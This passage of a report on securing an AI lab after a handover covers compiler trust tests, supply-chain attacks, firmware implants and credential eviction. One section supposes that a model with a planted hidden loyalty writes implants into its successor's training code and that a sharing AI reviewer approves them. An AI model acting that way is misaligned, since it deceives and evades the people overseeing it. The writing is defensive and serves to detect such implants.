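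The test depends on *T*, which may contain implants as long as none affects *s* in the same way as the implant in *A*. Wheeler recommends a compiler from a different developer, ideally one that no version of *A* has ever compiled. An old one is better still, since an attacker would have had trouble preparing it for a program that did not yet exist. The custodian should take *T* from protected original media, because someone could have doctored a copy on the internet. *T* can be very slow, as it only has to compile one program. Running the test on a different type of processor and operating system adds protection.

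Wheeler tried the method on tcc, a small C compiler, with GCC as the second compiler. The first attempt produced a mismatch, which he traced after much work to two innocent faults in tcc. One made tcc use longer forms of certain instructions than necessary, and the other left two unused bytes of a 12-byte number unset, so their contents varied. Once both were corrected, the files matched exactly. A mismatch can therefore have an innocent cause, and finding it may take weeks. Wheeler also acknowledges a weakness in the trial. He had used GCC to create the test copy of tcc, so an implant that GCC had passed on to tcc would have appeared on both sides of the comparison.

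A match shows only that the binary corresponds to the source, which may itself be malicious. Wheeler describes a "pop-up" attack, in which an attacker puts a self-copying implant into one version of a compiler's source and removes it from the next. The newest binary then still contains the implant, although the newest source is clean. He recommends repeating the test on every release, or at least regularly. A custodian therefore needs the full version history of any compiler that the laboratory maintained, with the binaries it used at each stage.

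Wheeler notes that a tester can treat all the software on a machine as *A*, including the operating system, if all the source is available. He also suggests that governments require vendors to supply complete source and build instructions, portable enough to work with an alternative compiler. The source need not become public, since a trusted body could run the tests and publish only the hashes. A transfer agreement could require the outgoing controller to supply the same materials.

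### Reproducible builds and a seed small enough to read

Diverse double-compiling needs a compiler that always gives the same output for the same input. Engineers call a build reproducible when this holds for the whole process of turning source into a finished program. Many ordinary builds are not reproducible because they write the time of day into the file, process files in whatever order the disk returns them, or record the name of the folder they ran in. Two untampered builds of the same source can then differ in thousands of places, and an implant could be hidden among the differences.

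Developers of Bitcoin's main software and of the Tor Browser, a program for anonymous browsing, adopted reproducible builds so that several people could compile each release and compare hashes. The volunteers behind Debian, a widely used version of the Linux operating system, have since made most of its tens of thousands of packages reproducible. An attacker who controls one build machine now has to control all the others too, or the hashes will not match.

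Comparing the delivered binaries with builds from source helps a custodian judge whether to trust the weights it received, because those binaries trained them. If a binary doesn't match its rebuilt version and nobody can explain why, the model it trained is suspect too. The custodian doesn't need a match to be safe from then on if it discards every delivered binary and runs only its own builds.

Every compiler needs an earlier compiler to build it, so trusting one means trusting the one before it. Bootstrapping, a separate effort, tries to start this chain with a program that a person can check by hand. In 2023 the developers of Guix, another Linux-based system, announced that they could build it from a starting program of 357 bytes, about the length of two or three sentences. That program builds a slightly more capable one, and so on through a simple C compiler, a version of tcc (the compiler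 Wheeler tested), and a series of old versions of GCC, up to a modern compiler. The builders still need a working machine, including its processor and firmware, an operating system kernel, and some prebuilt software to run the build scripts.

### SolarWinds and the xz library

In December 2020 the security company FireEye disclosed that intruders, whom the American government linked to Russian intelligence, had altered updates to Orion, a network-management program made by the Texan company SolarWinds. The intruders had broken into the system that built the program and left the stored source code unchanged, so reading the source would not have revealed the implant. SolarWinds signed the altered updates as usual, which confirmed only that they came from the company, and up to 18,000 customers installed them.

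If the build had been reproducible enough, comparing the shipped file with an independent build from the same source could have exposed the tampering. SolarWinds later began building its software in several separate environments and comparing the results. The case gives a custodian reason to distrust the delivered build servers even when the delivered repository looks clean.

The 2024 attack on xz, a compression library found on most Linux systems, worked differently. A volunteer had contributed to the project for about two years under a name that nobody has publicly tied to a real person, and had become one of its maintainers. Part of the implant was in the project's release archives but not in the public repository from which they supposedly came. The rest was in the repository, disguised as test data. Anyone who rebuilt the library from a release archive would have reproduced the implant,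 so a matching build would not have shown that the library was safe. Comparing the archive with the repository would have revealed the discrepancy. The custodian should therefore build from the version-controlled repository and ask what every binary file in it is for.

Neither discovery came from a review of the code. FireEye found the altered Orion updates while investigating a theft from its own network, about nine months after the first ones went out. Andres Freund, a software engineer at Microsoft, found the xz implant because remote logins on a test machine were taking about half a second longer than they should. He caught it before it reached the stable releases of the major Linux systems. A custodian could look for such side effects by comparing how long its own builds and the delivered programs take to do the same task. But the Orion and xz implants are ones that somebody found, and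 a better-made one might have no noticeable side effects.

### Compilers for AI chips

The software closest to the AI chips is the hardest to rebuild. Programs for Nvidia's chips are compiled in two steps. The first turns the source code into an intermediate language, which either Nvidia's compiler or the open-source compiler Clang can do. The second turns the intermediate language into instructions for the specific chip, and in practice AI developers depend on Nvidia's closed-source tool for this. Nvidia's main libraries for neural network arithmetic are also closed-source.

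Diverse double-compiling requires the source code of the suspect compiler and a second compiler that accepts it. Outsiders have neither for Nvidia's translator. AMD publishes the source of most of its equivalent software, which makes more checks possible on its chips. PyTorch, the most widely used framework for training models, is open and runs on both companies' chips. Building it independently removes some doubt about PyTorch itself, but not about the closed software beneath it.

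The outgoing controller did not write Nvidia's software, so the custodian can use a simpler check: download the same version directly from Nvidia and compare its hash with that of the copy on the delivered machines. If the hashes match, the outgoing controller did not alter the file, and the remaining suspicion falls on Nvidia, which any user of its chips has to trust. This reasoning fails where the outgoing controller designs its own chips. Google, for example, trains its models on its own chips and has published only part of the compiler software for them.

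One could also run the same calculations on chips from two makers and look for answers that differ by more than rounding error. Wheeler considers a similar technique, compiling large numbers of random test programs with two compilers and comparing how they run. He thinks this is extremely unlikely to find an implant like Thompson's, which acts only on particular programs. Random calculations would catch crude sabotage of the arithmetic, but for the same reason they would probably miss a library that misbehaves only in particular circumstances.

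### The Huawei centre

The British government has tried for years to confirm that the source code it reviewed was the code its networks ran. The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) opened in Banbury in November 2010, because Huawei, a Chinese company, supplied much of the country's telecommunications equipment. Huawei owned the centre, but all staff needed the British security clearance for frequent access to highly classified material. From 2014 a board chaired by the head of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), with a Huawei executive as deputy chair, published an annual report on the centre's work. The centre received Huawei's source code and equipment, and by the end of 2018 it had 38 staff, including people who had accepted job offers.

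The reviewers wanted "binary equivalence", meaning that they could compile the source they had read and get a program equivalent to the one in the British networks. They first tried in 2011 and failed because Huawei's headquarters had been sending only the source for features that British operators had bought. According to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2018*, Huawei redelivered all the source in 2017, and every new package contained more code than before. The centre and Huawei then worked on four pilot products, and after "significant effort from all sides" only one could be built repeatedly from source. No British operator could install that version, because it depended on other software versions that their networks did not have.

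The board's *Annual Report 2019* traces the trouble to the way Huawei built its software:

- The virtual machines used for building were not clean at the start, and many held leftover source code from earlier builds.
- Some of the tools were long out of support, and some gave different output on different runs.
- Components with the same version number had significant differences.
- The centre could not easily recreate many of the build environments.

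The centre had described many of these problems in 2016, but Huawei rejected the findings at the time. By 2019 the reviewers doubted that it was worth continuing the matching exercise before Huawei had redesigned its build process from scratch.

The *Annual Report 2020* records that the centre had verified only eight product builds by the end of 2019, eight years after the first attempt. Each was still a special project for Britain rather than a normal result of Huawei's process, so the NCSC had no confidence that this progress would last. The four operators were also running five versions of the same 5G base station, which made the problem worse. The *Annual Report 2021* notes further progress on binary equivalence but no overall improvement in the quality of Huawei's software.

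The board never reported finding an implant. It reported several hundred vulnerabilities and issues in 2018 alone, but the NCSC did not believe that the defects resulted from Chinese state interference, a view repeated in Huawei's *Media Statement Regarding the 2019 HCSEC Oversight Board Report* (2019). Without the match, though, nobody could be confident that the programs in use came from the reviewed source, so the board could give "only limited assurance" about the risk. In July 2020 the government ordered operators to stop buying Huawei's 5G equipment and to remove it by the end of 2027. The immediate reason was American sanctions, which forced Huawei to replace components and left the NCSC doubting that it could assess the new ones.

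Huawei had strong commercial reasons to help and still took most of a decade to produce eight matching builds. An outgoing controller has less reason to help once the transfer is over, and its engineers may have left. The custodian would do better to make a successful rebuild a condition of the transfer. The laboratory would hand over the complete source, tools and build instructions, and the custodian's staff would compile the main programs on clean machines while the laboratory's engineers are still there to explain failures. The custodian has one advantage over the centre, because it will own the build process and can simplify it. But AI code changes much faster than the code in telephone equipment, so the rebuilds would have to match the version in use on the day of the transfer and, for the reason given earlier, the versions that trained the present weights.

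### Code written by the model under suspicion

Rebuilding proves that a program matches its source, but somebody still has to read the source. At a frontier laboratory, the model that the custodian is trying to assess will have written much of it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that Claude was writing more than 80% of merged code as of May, up from low single digits before February 2025. Such figures depend on how a company counts. In January, a spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the company-wide share was between 70% and 90%. Engineers at Anthropic were also merging about eight times as much code per day as in 2024, although the company warns that this overstates the gain in productivity.

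If the outgoing controller planted a secret loyalty in a model that wrote training code, the model could have put implants into the code that trains its successor. Those implants could remain after the custodian replaced the weights. A model with no hidden loyalty could also have written an implant because a manager asked for a feature without explaining its purpose. Nobody has reported either case at a frontier laboratory, but a custodian that checks only the weights or only the code would miss a problem in the other.

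Review at the laboratory may not have been independent either. At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer reads proposed changes before they enter the codebase. The company estimates that this reviewer would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai service. Those bugs were accidental, however, and a reviewer that shared the author's hidden loyalty could approve an implant on purpose. The custodian should not review inherited code with the inherited model or any other model the outgoing controller trained.

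People cannot easily fill the gap by reading the code. If it runs to ten million lines and a careful reader gets through 100 lines an hour, reading it once would take 100,000 hours, or about a year and a half for a team the size of the Huawei centre's. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck as Claude produces code faster than people can read it. A custodian's engineers could instead concentrate on the code that handles training data, scores answers, draws random numbers and updates the weights, which is probably a small part of the total. They could also rewrite some of that code and compare the results.

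For the rest, the custodian can use a model from an unrelated developer, for the same reason that Wheeler wants an unrelated compiler. Wheeler also advises that the second compiler should never have been built with the first. Similarly, a reviewing model might have inherited some of the suspect model's habits if it was trained on that model's answers, as developers sometimes do. Comparing models is much less exact than comparing compilers, however. In Wheeler's test, two compilers given the same source must end in identical files. Two models asked whether a program is safe can disagree even if neither has been tampered with, and both can miss the same well-hidden flaw.

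The code's history offers some help. Before February 2025 people had written nearly all of Anthropic's code, so a copy from that time would be a useful reference for parts that have changed little since. The NCSC expected Huawei to be able to trace each binary to its source code and to the person who wrote it. If a laboratory recorded which version of its model wrote each change, the custodian could trace its code in the same way. If an audit later exposed a backdoor in one version, the engineers could start by reviewing the code that version wrote.

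## Firmware and hardware in the transferred machines

If the transfer includes a data centre, the rebuilt programs may run on machines that have stood in the outgoing controller's buildings for years. Each server contains many programmable microcontrollers, small computers that run their own firmware beneath the operating system. Regenscheid (2017), in *Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines*, a draft that the standards agency NIST finalised in 2018, puts their number at tens or hundreds per system. An audit of the weights or the source code would not find an implant in one of them.

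### The computers inside a server

An AI server typically has one or two general-purpose processors and eight accelerators, the chips that do most of the arithmetic in training. Several kinds of parts in the server run software below the operating system.

| Part | What its firmware does | What an altered version could do |
|---|---|---|
| Boot firmware | Starts the processor and loads the operating system | Change the operating system as it loads |
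| Management controller | Lets staff operate the server from a distance | Take over the whole server |
| Network cards | Move data between servers | Copy or redirect traffic |
| Accelerators | Manage the chip's memory and calculations | Corrupt results or expose the weights |
| Drives | Find and return stored data | Return altered files, or keep files that staff had deleted |
| Power equipment | Distributes and switches electricity | Cut the supply |

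The baseboard management controller would be the most useful of these to a party that wanted to keep access after the transfer. It is a separate small computer on the server's main circuit board, with its own processor, operating system and network address, and it runs even while the server is off. Administrators use it to restart or repair thousands of machines remotely. According to the firmware security company Eclypsium, it has continual access to the server's files, memory, screen and keyboard, and can send data to an outside network. Industrial Cyber's *CISA, NSA release information sheet to network defenders on protecting BMCs* reports that hackers can also use it to disable security features that protect the server as it starts.

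Nvidia's GB200, GB300 and B300 systems have an additional controller for the accelerators. GCVE (2025), a public register of vulnerabilities, lists a flaw that could let an administrator of the main controller gain administrator access to this one too.

Reinstalling the operating system does not change any of this, because the installer writes only to the server's disks, and the management controller's firmware, settings and accounts are on a separate memory chip. Moore (2026) points out in *Lights Out* that replacing the disks does not help either. InfoQ's *BMC Vulnerabilities Put Thousands of Servers at Risk of Hardware-Level Compromise* (2026) notes that security software runs above the controller and may not detect anything that happens beneath it.

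### Cloudborne

The closest observed parallel to a transfer is Cloudborne, an experiment that Eclypsium published in February 2019. The researchers rented a whole physical server from SoftLayer, a hosting business that IBM had bought in 2013. They changed one bit of the management controller's firmware, in a comment where it would have no effect, and added an administrator account for themselves on the controller. Then they returned the server to IBM, which prepared it for the next customer.

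The researchers used a different customer account to rent more servers until they received the same one, which they recognised by its serial number. IBM had removed the extra administrator account, but the altered firmware and the controller's logs were still there, and the controller's main password had not changed. A custodian that deleted unfamiliar accounts and reinstalled the operating system could also leave altered firmware in place. The researchers had only a customer's access to the server, while the party handing over the machines could have opened the case.

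Eclypsium told IBM about the problem in September 2018. IBM acknowledged the message, referred the researchers to its contact forms in October, and did not reply when they said in November that they planned to publish. On 25 February 2019, the day before publication, IBM issued a notice. According to the copy in Symmetrical Data Security's *Vulnerability involving IBM Cloud Baseboard Management Controller (BMC) Firmware* (2019), IBM would now erase the logs, generate new passwords, and rewrite every controller with factory firmware before the next customer received the server.

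SC Media's *IBM updates firmware to fix flaw in cloud server's BMC component* reports that IBM rated the flaw as low severity. In its notice, IBM stressed that the controller has little processing power and memory. Eclypsium scored the flaw 9.3 out of 10 because the controller commands a much larger machine. Eclypsium's view is more relevant to a custodian, since a small program is enough to open a way into the server. Tech Monitor reports that on the morning of 26 February, despite the reported firmware rewriting, Eclypsium still had unauthorised access to hardware in IBM's cloud.

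### Flaws in the controllers of AI servers

Later research has found serious flaws in the controllers that AI servers use. NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* reports that the company's security team found 18 vulnerabilities in widely used controller firmware from the supplier AMI. From the controller, the team reached the server's operating system without a login for it. NVIDIA's DGX H100, a server built for AI, uses a controller of this general kind.

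In June 2025 the US cybersecurity agency CISA confirmed that attackers were exploiting another flaw in AMI's firmware. Eclypsium's *A Historic First* says this was the first management controller flaw on CISA's list of known exploited vulnerabilities. Eclypsium had found it while following up a similar flaw that AMI had already fixed. *Remotely Exploitable AMI Vulnerabilities Introduce Risk In Cloud Infrastructure Supply Chain* reports that Eclypsium confirmed the new flaw on a Cray server that HPE sells for AI work.

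Moore, who founded the security company runZero, scanned 126,761 management controllers inside corporate networks in 2026. According to TechSpot, nearly 29% had at least one critical vulnerability. On some models the firmware had no signature, or an administrator could install a lasting implant or replace the keys that the controller uses to check updates. The party handing over the machines would have had administrator rights on all of them, so it could have made these changes on the affected models. runZero's *Lights Out BMC Research* also lists power equipment among the affected products. AhnLab's *Security Update Advisory for NVIDIA (Networking Bluefield ConnectX) Products* (2026) reports that Nvidia fixed flaws in its network cards in July 2026.

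These flaws are manufacturers' mistakes, and none is evidence that somebody hid an implant in an AI cluster. But a former owner that knows which machines have an unpatched flaw may not need an implant, and could plausibly deny leaving the flaw on purpose. The custodian should therefore install current firmware even where it finds nothing suspicious, and connect the controllers only to a closed network.

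### Reading, rewriting and replacing firmware

The custodian can read the firmware out of a machine and compare it with the manufacturer's copy. As with Nvidia's closed software, the clean reference comes from a company that had no part in the transfer. In the Cloudborne experiment, this comparison would have exposed the changed bit. However, the same memory often holds settings, serial numbers and logs, which differ even between machines nobody has tampered with, so somebody has to examine those parts separately. Altered firmware could also return the manufacturer's version instead of its own contents. A technician can avoid this by connecting a reader directly to the memory chip.

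Rewriting the firmware (reflashing) removes even an undetected implant, but only if the process bypasses the suspect software. Moore cites iLOBleed, an implant that researchers discovered in 2021 on management controllers in HPE servers. When administrators tried to upgrade the firmware, the implant simulated the upgrade and stayed in place. The custodian should therefore write to the chip directly, or through separate recovery hardware, and then read its contents back to check them. It should also use the newest release, since an older one may have a valid signature but known flaws.

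Regenscheid's guidelines set out three principles for a well-designed machine. Protection means that only authentic updates can change the firmware, detection means that the machine can recognise corrupted firmware, and recovery means that it can restore a good version. Manufacturers have to build these features in, so a custodian can do little more than check which of its machines have them. These features may differ between parts of the same server. As TechTarget explains, a disk controller can have its own microcontroller and firmware, and may need its own means of recovery.

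If the custodian cannot read or rewrite a part's firmware, it can replace the part. Drives and network cards cost little compared with accelerators, and on some newer servers the management controller sits on a removable card. Replacing every accelerator, however, would cost almost as much as buying a new cluster. Replacement parts should come from the manufacturer, not the outgoing controller's stock.

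### What a signed measurement proves

Some machines can report which firmware they started with. They do this through measured boot, in which each stage of the start-up computes a hash of the next stage before running it. The process begins with a root of trust, the component that checks the rest of the machine's software and that nothing else checks. If *Fᵢ* is the firmware of stage *i*, *H* is the hash function and ‖ means joining two strings together, the running record is

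*rᵢ* = *H*(*rᵢ₋₁* ‖ *H*(*Fᵢ*)).

The final value depends on every stage and their order, and no later stage can reset it. The custodian sends the chip a fresh random number, and the chip signs it together with the record, so nobody can replay an old answer. The custodian then checks the signature against the chip maker's certificate and compares the record with the value that the manufacturer's firmware should produce.

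A valid signature proves that a chip holding a certified key reported those hashes after the custodian's request. A matching record shows that the machine started with the expected firmware only if the chip maker built the chip honestly and kept its keys secret, the expected values came from the manufacturer, and the chip that answered is the one in the server under test. The last condition matters because another machine could answer in the server's place. Even then, the expected firmware may contain a flaw that somebody exploits after the measurement, and the record omits parts that do not take part in measured boot.

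The root of trust can also fail. In January 2025, the server maker Supermicro released a fix for a flaw that let attackers install altered firmware on its management controllers. The security company Binarly found a way round the fix. It also found a related flaw that SecurityWeek's *Patch Bypassed for Supermicro Vulnerability Allowing BMC Hack* says also bypassed the root of trust. Supermicro had no evidence that attackers had used either. *Broken Trust* (Matrosov and Pagani, 2026) reports that Supermicro needed a year and three rounds of fixes, the last in January 2026, and that it kept the same signing keys afterwards on two models they examined. Other changes currently stop anyone reinstalling the vulnerable versions, but Matrosov and Pagani warn that this may become possible again.

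Caliptra is an open design for a root of trust that chip makers can build into processors and accelerators. AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia announced it in 2022 through the Open Compute Project, which publishes hardware designs. It starts from code that the factory fixes in the chip and measures the firmware that loads next. It then derives signing keys from those measurements and a secret unique to the chip, so changing the firmware changes the keys. Anyone can inspect the design, which matters because Google and Microsoft also develop frontier models and could be outgoing controllers. But an outsider cannot recompile a chip as it can a program, so the custodian still has to trust that the factory built the published design. Clusters built before Caliptra was available will not have it.

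### Crypto AG

The manufacturer can be the party that keeps access, as with the Swiss company Crypto AG, which sold encryption machines to more than 120 countries. In February 2020 the Washington Post and the broadcasters ZDF and SRF, using an internal CIA history, reported that the CIA and West German intelligence had secretly bought the company in 1970. The owners arranged for many of the machines to use ciphers that looked strong but that their codebreakers could break. The Germans sold their share in the early 1990s, and the CIA remained an owner until 2018.

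The access came from a weakness in the machine's design, so it required no hidden transmitter or tampering with individual machines. A customer that compared its machine with another of the same model would have found them identical. Reflashing the firmware from the manufacturer's copy would have restored the weakness, and a signed measurement would have confirmed the firmware as genuine.

After the Falklands War of 1982, Argentina suspected that its Crypto AG machines had exposed its messages. The company sent an expert, who blamed an outdated speech-scrambling device and assured the Argentines that the main product was secure, and they kept buying. A custodian that finds something odd should therefore test the outgoing controller's explanation independently. Some of Crypto AG's own engineers had also noticed weak ciphers, which is a reason to question engineers as well as managers after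 a transfer.

An outgoing controller would have the same opportunity only if it designed its own chips, as Google does. A laboratory that bought its servers could alter individual machines but not the product line.

### Examining chips and untrusted equipment

An implant in a chip's circuits would survive any reflashing. A laboratory can look for one by removing the chip's layers, photographing the circuits with an electron microscope, and comparing the images with the design. In 2023, researchers in Bochum tested such a method by comparing four chips with design files that deliberately differed from them in 40 small places. They found 37 of the differences, with about 500 false alarms among some 1.5 million circuit elements. Those chips were several generations older than a current accelerator, which has tens of billions of transistors. The custodian would also need the design from the manufacturer,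 and the examination destroys the chip.

Arms inspectors have long had to work with equipment that they or their hosts do not trust. Under the INF Treaty of 1987, which eliminated two classes of American and Soviet missiles, inspectors brought their own instruments, and the host country could examine them on arrival. Between visits, the instruments could stay in a storage area that was opened only when both sides were present.

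Measuring a nuclear warhead is harder because its radiation can reveal how it works. The host may insist on supplying the instrument and fitting it with an information barrier that shows inspectors only a yes or a no. Specialists distinguish between certification, which assures the host that the instrument reveals no secrets, and authentication, which assures the inspectors that its results are genuine.

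One proposed way to authenticate such an instrument is random selection. The two sides agree on a design and the host builds several copies. The inspectors then choose at random which copy to use and which to take home and dismantle. Suppose that there are ten copies, that the inspectors dismantle four, and that the host has rigged *j* of the ten. The chance that the inspectors use a rigged copy without finding another among the four is

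(*j*/10) × C(10 − *j*, 4) / C(9, 4),

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. The host does best by rigging two copies, and even then it succeeds only about 11% of the time, provided that dismantling always exposes a rigged copy.

As another safeguard, the physicists Moritz Kütt and Alexander Glaser suggested building the instrument around a 1970s processor, whose makers could hardly have hidden a circuit meant to deceive warhead inspectors decades later. Wheeler recommends an old compiler for the same reason.

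A custodian has no say in the design of the servers it inherits, and it can't train a frontier model on processors from the 1970s. But it can reassign servers to new jobs at random after the transfer, so that if the machine that used to store the weights contains an implant, it may end up doing something unimportant. It can also choose at random which machines to dismantle, and do so only after taking possession, when the outgoing controller can no longer swap them.

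### Sampling, or reflashing everything

If *k* of *N* servers contain implants and the custodian inspects *n* chosen at random, the chance that it misses every implant is

P(miss) = C(*N* − *k*, *n*) / C(*N*, *n*).

The numerator counts the samples that contain only clean servers, and the denominator counts all possible samples. The formula assumes that an inspection always recognises an implant. For a cluster of 1,250 servers, or 10,000 accelerators at eight per server, it gives these results:

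| Servers with implants | Chance that 100 inspections miss them all | Inspections for a 95% chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.4% | 72 |
| 5 | 66% | 563 |
| 1 | 92% | 1,188 |

Sampling is good at finding an implant that is in many servers. But an outgoing controller may need an implant in only one machine, such as the one that stores the weights or the one through which administrators reach the others. The custodian should inspect or replace all such machines, and sample only among the ordinary ones. Sampling is even less reliable when inspections can miss an implant. If each inspection has a 90% chance of recognising one, a single implant has a 10% chance of going undetected even when the custodian inspects all 1,250 servers.

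Let *a* be the cost of inspecting a server and *r* the cost of reflashing it. Reflashing the whole cluster costs less than inspecting a sample when

*r* / *a* < *n* / *N*.

For five implants and a 95% chance of finding at least one, the right-hand side is 563/1,250, or 0.45. It is 0.95 for one implant and 0.06 for 50. Reading a memory chip takes almost the same work as rewriting it, so *r* is probably close to *a*. However, *r* may be lower, because inspectors also have to explain harmless differences. Sampling is therefore usually cheaper unless the custodian is worried about a single implant.

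Reflashing everything is better than inspecting a sample wherever the custodian can rewrite the firmware and has a trustworthy copy. Reflashing removes implants whether or not anybody knew about them. If the custodian inspects a sample and finds an implant, it has to reflash everything anyway, and if it finds none, any implants it missed are still there. If a technician needs two hours per server, ten people could reflash 1,250 servers in a little over six weeks, which is a modest amount of work for a cluster of this size.

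Reflashing also destroys evidence, so the custodian should first copy the firmware from the special machines and from a random sample of, say, 72 others. Finding an implant in the copies would be a reason to distrust the weights and code as well. Boards and chips can't be rewritten, so the custodian has to choose between sampling and replacing them. If a server costs $300,000, dismantling 72 of them would destroy equipment worth $21.6 million and would still probably miss an implant in only a handful of machines.

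## Undisclosed accounts, keys and agents left running

A former owner that still has a working login does not need an implant in the weights, code or firmware. Large organisations accumulate thousands of logins and keys, many of them for programs, and staff forget some of them. An outgoing controller could deliberately leave a login or key among the forgotten ones and, if the custodian found it, plausibly say that it had been forgotten too.

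### Access that can create more access

A large AI operation usually has at least these kinds of standing access:

| Access | What its holder can do | How it can lead to new access |
|---|---|---|
| Administrator accounts | Change settings on machines and networks | Create further accounts |
| Service accounts | Act as a program, usually with no person signing in | Gain extra passwords or keys that few people would notice |
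| Identity system's signing key | Vouch for who somebody is | Sign in as anyone |
| Certificate authority | Issue the certificates by which machines recognise one another | Make an outside machine look like one of the custodian's |
| Code-signing keys | Mark software as genuine | Get altered software past the checks |
| Cloud ownership accounts | Control everything rented from a cloud company | Replace all the other administrators |
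| Automated build tokens | Fetch source code and publish finished programs | Add code to the next release |
| Supplier support links | Connect from outside to repair equipment | Admit anyone the supplier takes for the customer |
| Update channels | Deliver software to many machines | Install a program on all of them at once |
| Backups | Restore lost data | Bring back deleted accounts and old passwords |

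A key is a string of numbers, so an outgoing controller can hand it over and keep a copy without leaving a trace. The custodian therefore has to replace every secret it receives, even if nobody seems to have misused it. It also has to ask each supplier who it has on file as the customer's contact, because the supplier's help desk may reset a password for that person.

Changing the passwords of known accounts leaves the other rows of the table untouched. Suppose that the custodian changes every administrator's password but misses one build token. Its holder could alter an internal program, wait for an administrator to run it, and use that administrator's rights to create a new account. To see how far access can spread, let *A₀* be everything the former owner could use on the day of the transfer, and repeat

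*Aₙ₊₁* = *Aₙ* ∪ {everything that the access in *Aₙ* can create or read}

until the set stops growing. The custodian has to replace the whole final set, because whatever it leaves may recreate the rest. Investigators do something similar after a break-in. CISA's *Eviction Guidance for Networks Affected by the SolarWinds and Active Directory/M365 Compromise* tells agencies to map every possibly stolen credential to the systems it opened. After a break-in, *A₀* may be one server. In a transfer, the outgoing controller ran everything, so *A₀* is already the whole system.

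### San Francisco's city network in 2008

An administrator can cause trouble by withholding access as well as by keeping it. The California Court of Appeal's *P. v. Childs* (2013) describes how Terry Childs, San Francisco's principal network engineer, became the only person with the passwords to the network that served more than 65 city departments. He had disabled password recovery and stored the core devices' settings only in memory that a power cut would erase.

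On 9 July 2008 managers reassigned him and asked for the passwords. He said he no longer had access, and later gave passwords that did not work. The network kept running, but for twelve days nobody else could repair it, change it or connect new departments. The city postponed planned electrical work because losing power would have wiped the settings.

When staff searched Childs's laboratory, they found two padlocked filing cabinets with holes cut in the sides for cables. The devices inside were running and could have let somebody into the network from outside. Childs had also installed dial-in equipment at two other sites, which kept no record of its use. Staff disconnected the devices in the cabinets and set up monitoring for intrusions. The lockout ended on 21 July, when Childs, by then under arrest, gave the mayor the passwords and a backup of the settings through his attorney.

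A jury convicted him of disrupting or denying computer services, and he was sentenced to four years in prison and ordered to repay almost $1.5 million. He said he had been protecting the network from careless managers. The trial court dismissed three further charges about the modems, so the conviction covered the access he withheld but not the hidden routes he had built.

The city spent $646,000 on consultants and $220,000 in staff time, whereas an expert estimated that rebuilding the settings from scratch would cost $300,000. Rebuilding would have interrupted services, but the figures suggest that a custodian should not assume that recovering an inherited system is cheaper. The custodian should also test every password and save a copy of every device's settings while the outgoing engineers are still there and before it switches anything off.

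### Forged sign-in tokens

Most large organisations use single sign-on. An employee signs in once to an identity system, which confirms their identity to other services, including cloud services. The NSA's *Detecting Abuse of Authentication Mechanisms* (2020) describes the signed messages, called assertions or tokens, that carry this confirmation. They typically contain a name, a list of permissions and an expiry time.

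The identity system digitally signs each login token, and a service accepts any token whose signature is valid. Anyone with a copy of the signing key can therefore forge a token for any employee, including the most senior administrator, without knowing a password. MITRE's *Forge Web Credentials*, an entry in a public catalogue of attack methods, notes that a forger can also choose the token's permissions and its lifetime, which is one hour by default.

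The intruders in the SolarWinds case forged tokens in this way. CISA's *Advanced Persistent Threat Compromise of Government Agencies* (2020) suggests looking for tokens that a service accepted but that have no matching sign-in record in the identity system. A custodian can run this check from the first day, but it should collect both sets of records itself, since the outgoing controller could have edited the old ones.

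According to Microsoft's *Advice for incident responders on recovery from systemic identity compromises* (2020), replacing the signing key only once leaves the old key working, because the system gives other services a grace period to switch to the new one. Administrators have to replace the key twice in a prescribed way, update the cloud service's copy and cancel existing sessions.

The former owner may also have set the cloud service to trust another key. MITRE explains that someone with enough rights can connect their own identity server and sign tokens there. CISA believes the 2020 intruders did this in at least one incident. It also saw them add credentials to the accounts of existing applications, which let them read data without leaving much evidence.

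### Moving into a new identity system

CISA published its eviction guidance for networks that the 2020 intruders had entered, and says that agencies must complete the steps in order. In shortened form, they are:

1. Disconnect the network from the internet.
2. Reset the account that signs internal login tickets, wait for the change to spread, and reset it again.
3. Remove the implants already found, and check the software of network devices against the manufacturer's hashes.
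4. Cancel any second-factor login devices that nobody can account for, and rebuild the affected machines.
5. Replace every secret, from administrators' passwords to the keys that protect network equipment.
6. Cut the link between the local identity system and the cloud, clean up the cloud accounts, and cancel all existing tokens.
7. Restart the machines, verify each step, and reconnect to the internet once senior leaders are confident in the result.

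The order matters because an implant on a machine not yet rebuilt could capture the new passwords. Microsoft would first give the response team separate accounts and means of communication so that the intruder cannot follow its plans.

These steps clean the existing local identity system and keep it in use. According to Microsoft, the approach with the highest assurance for cloud sign-in is to remove the old trust link entirely. Microsoft adds that an organisation can regain control with high confidence even after an incomplete investigation, but that doing so significantly disrupts its business, so most organisations instead fix what their investigation found.

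A custodian has more reason to accept the disruption, because its investigation will always be incomplete. The outgoing controller had years to prepare and kept the records that investigators would use. Investigators also have many places to search. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Detecting and Mitigating Active Directory Compromises* (2024), written by agencies from five countries, describes 17 common techniques for attacking Active Directory, Microsoft's widely used identity system. The custodian should therefore build a new identity system on machines it trusts, with new keys and no link to the old one. After the firmware checks in the previous section, it can then reinstall each inherited machine and enrol it in the new system.

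If the custodian copies data but no accounts to a new system, undeclared accounts in the old one will not carry over. People would get new accounts after showing identification in person, and a program would get one only when a named employee could explain what it does. Some programs will stop working, and each failure will reveal a dependency that nobody had listed. The custodian should keep an offline copy of the old system for investigators.

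In Dark Reading's *The Long Road to Rebuilding Trust After Golden SAML-Like Attacks*, an expert from the security company Mandiant says organisations can rebuild trust with little disruption if they have an up-to-date inventory of their cloud applications and a rehearsed plan. A custodian starts with the outgoing controller's inventory, so it should compile its own by watching which services the machines contact. It can rehearse the plan on one small cluster. Engineers can stop a training run at a checkpoint and resume it on rebuilt machines.

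### Generating new keys in front of witnesses

The custodian can trust the new system only if it can trust the system's keys. If an employee who came with the transfer generated them alone on a laptop, the custodian could not know whether a copy exists. In a key ceremony, a device generates the key while several people watch, the steps follow a written script, and no one person can use the key afterwards.

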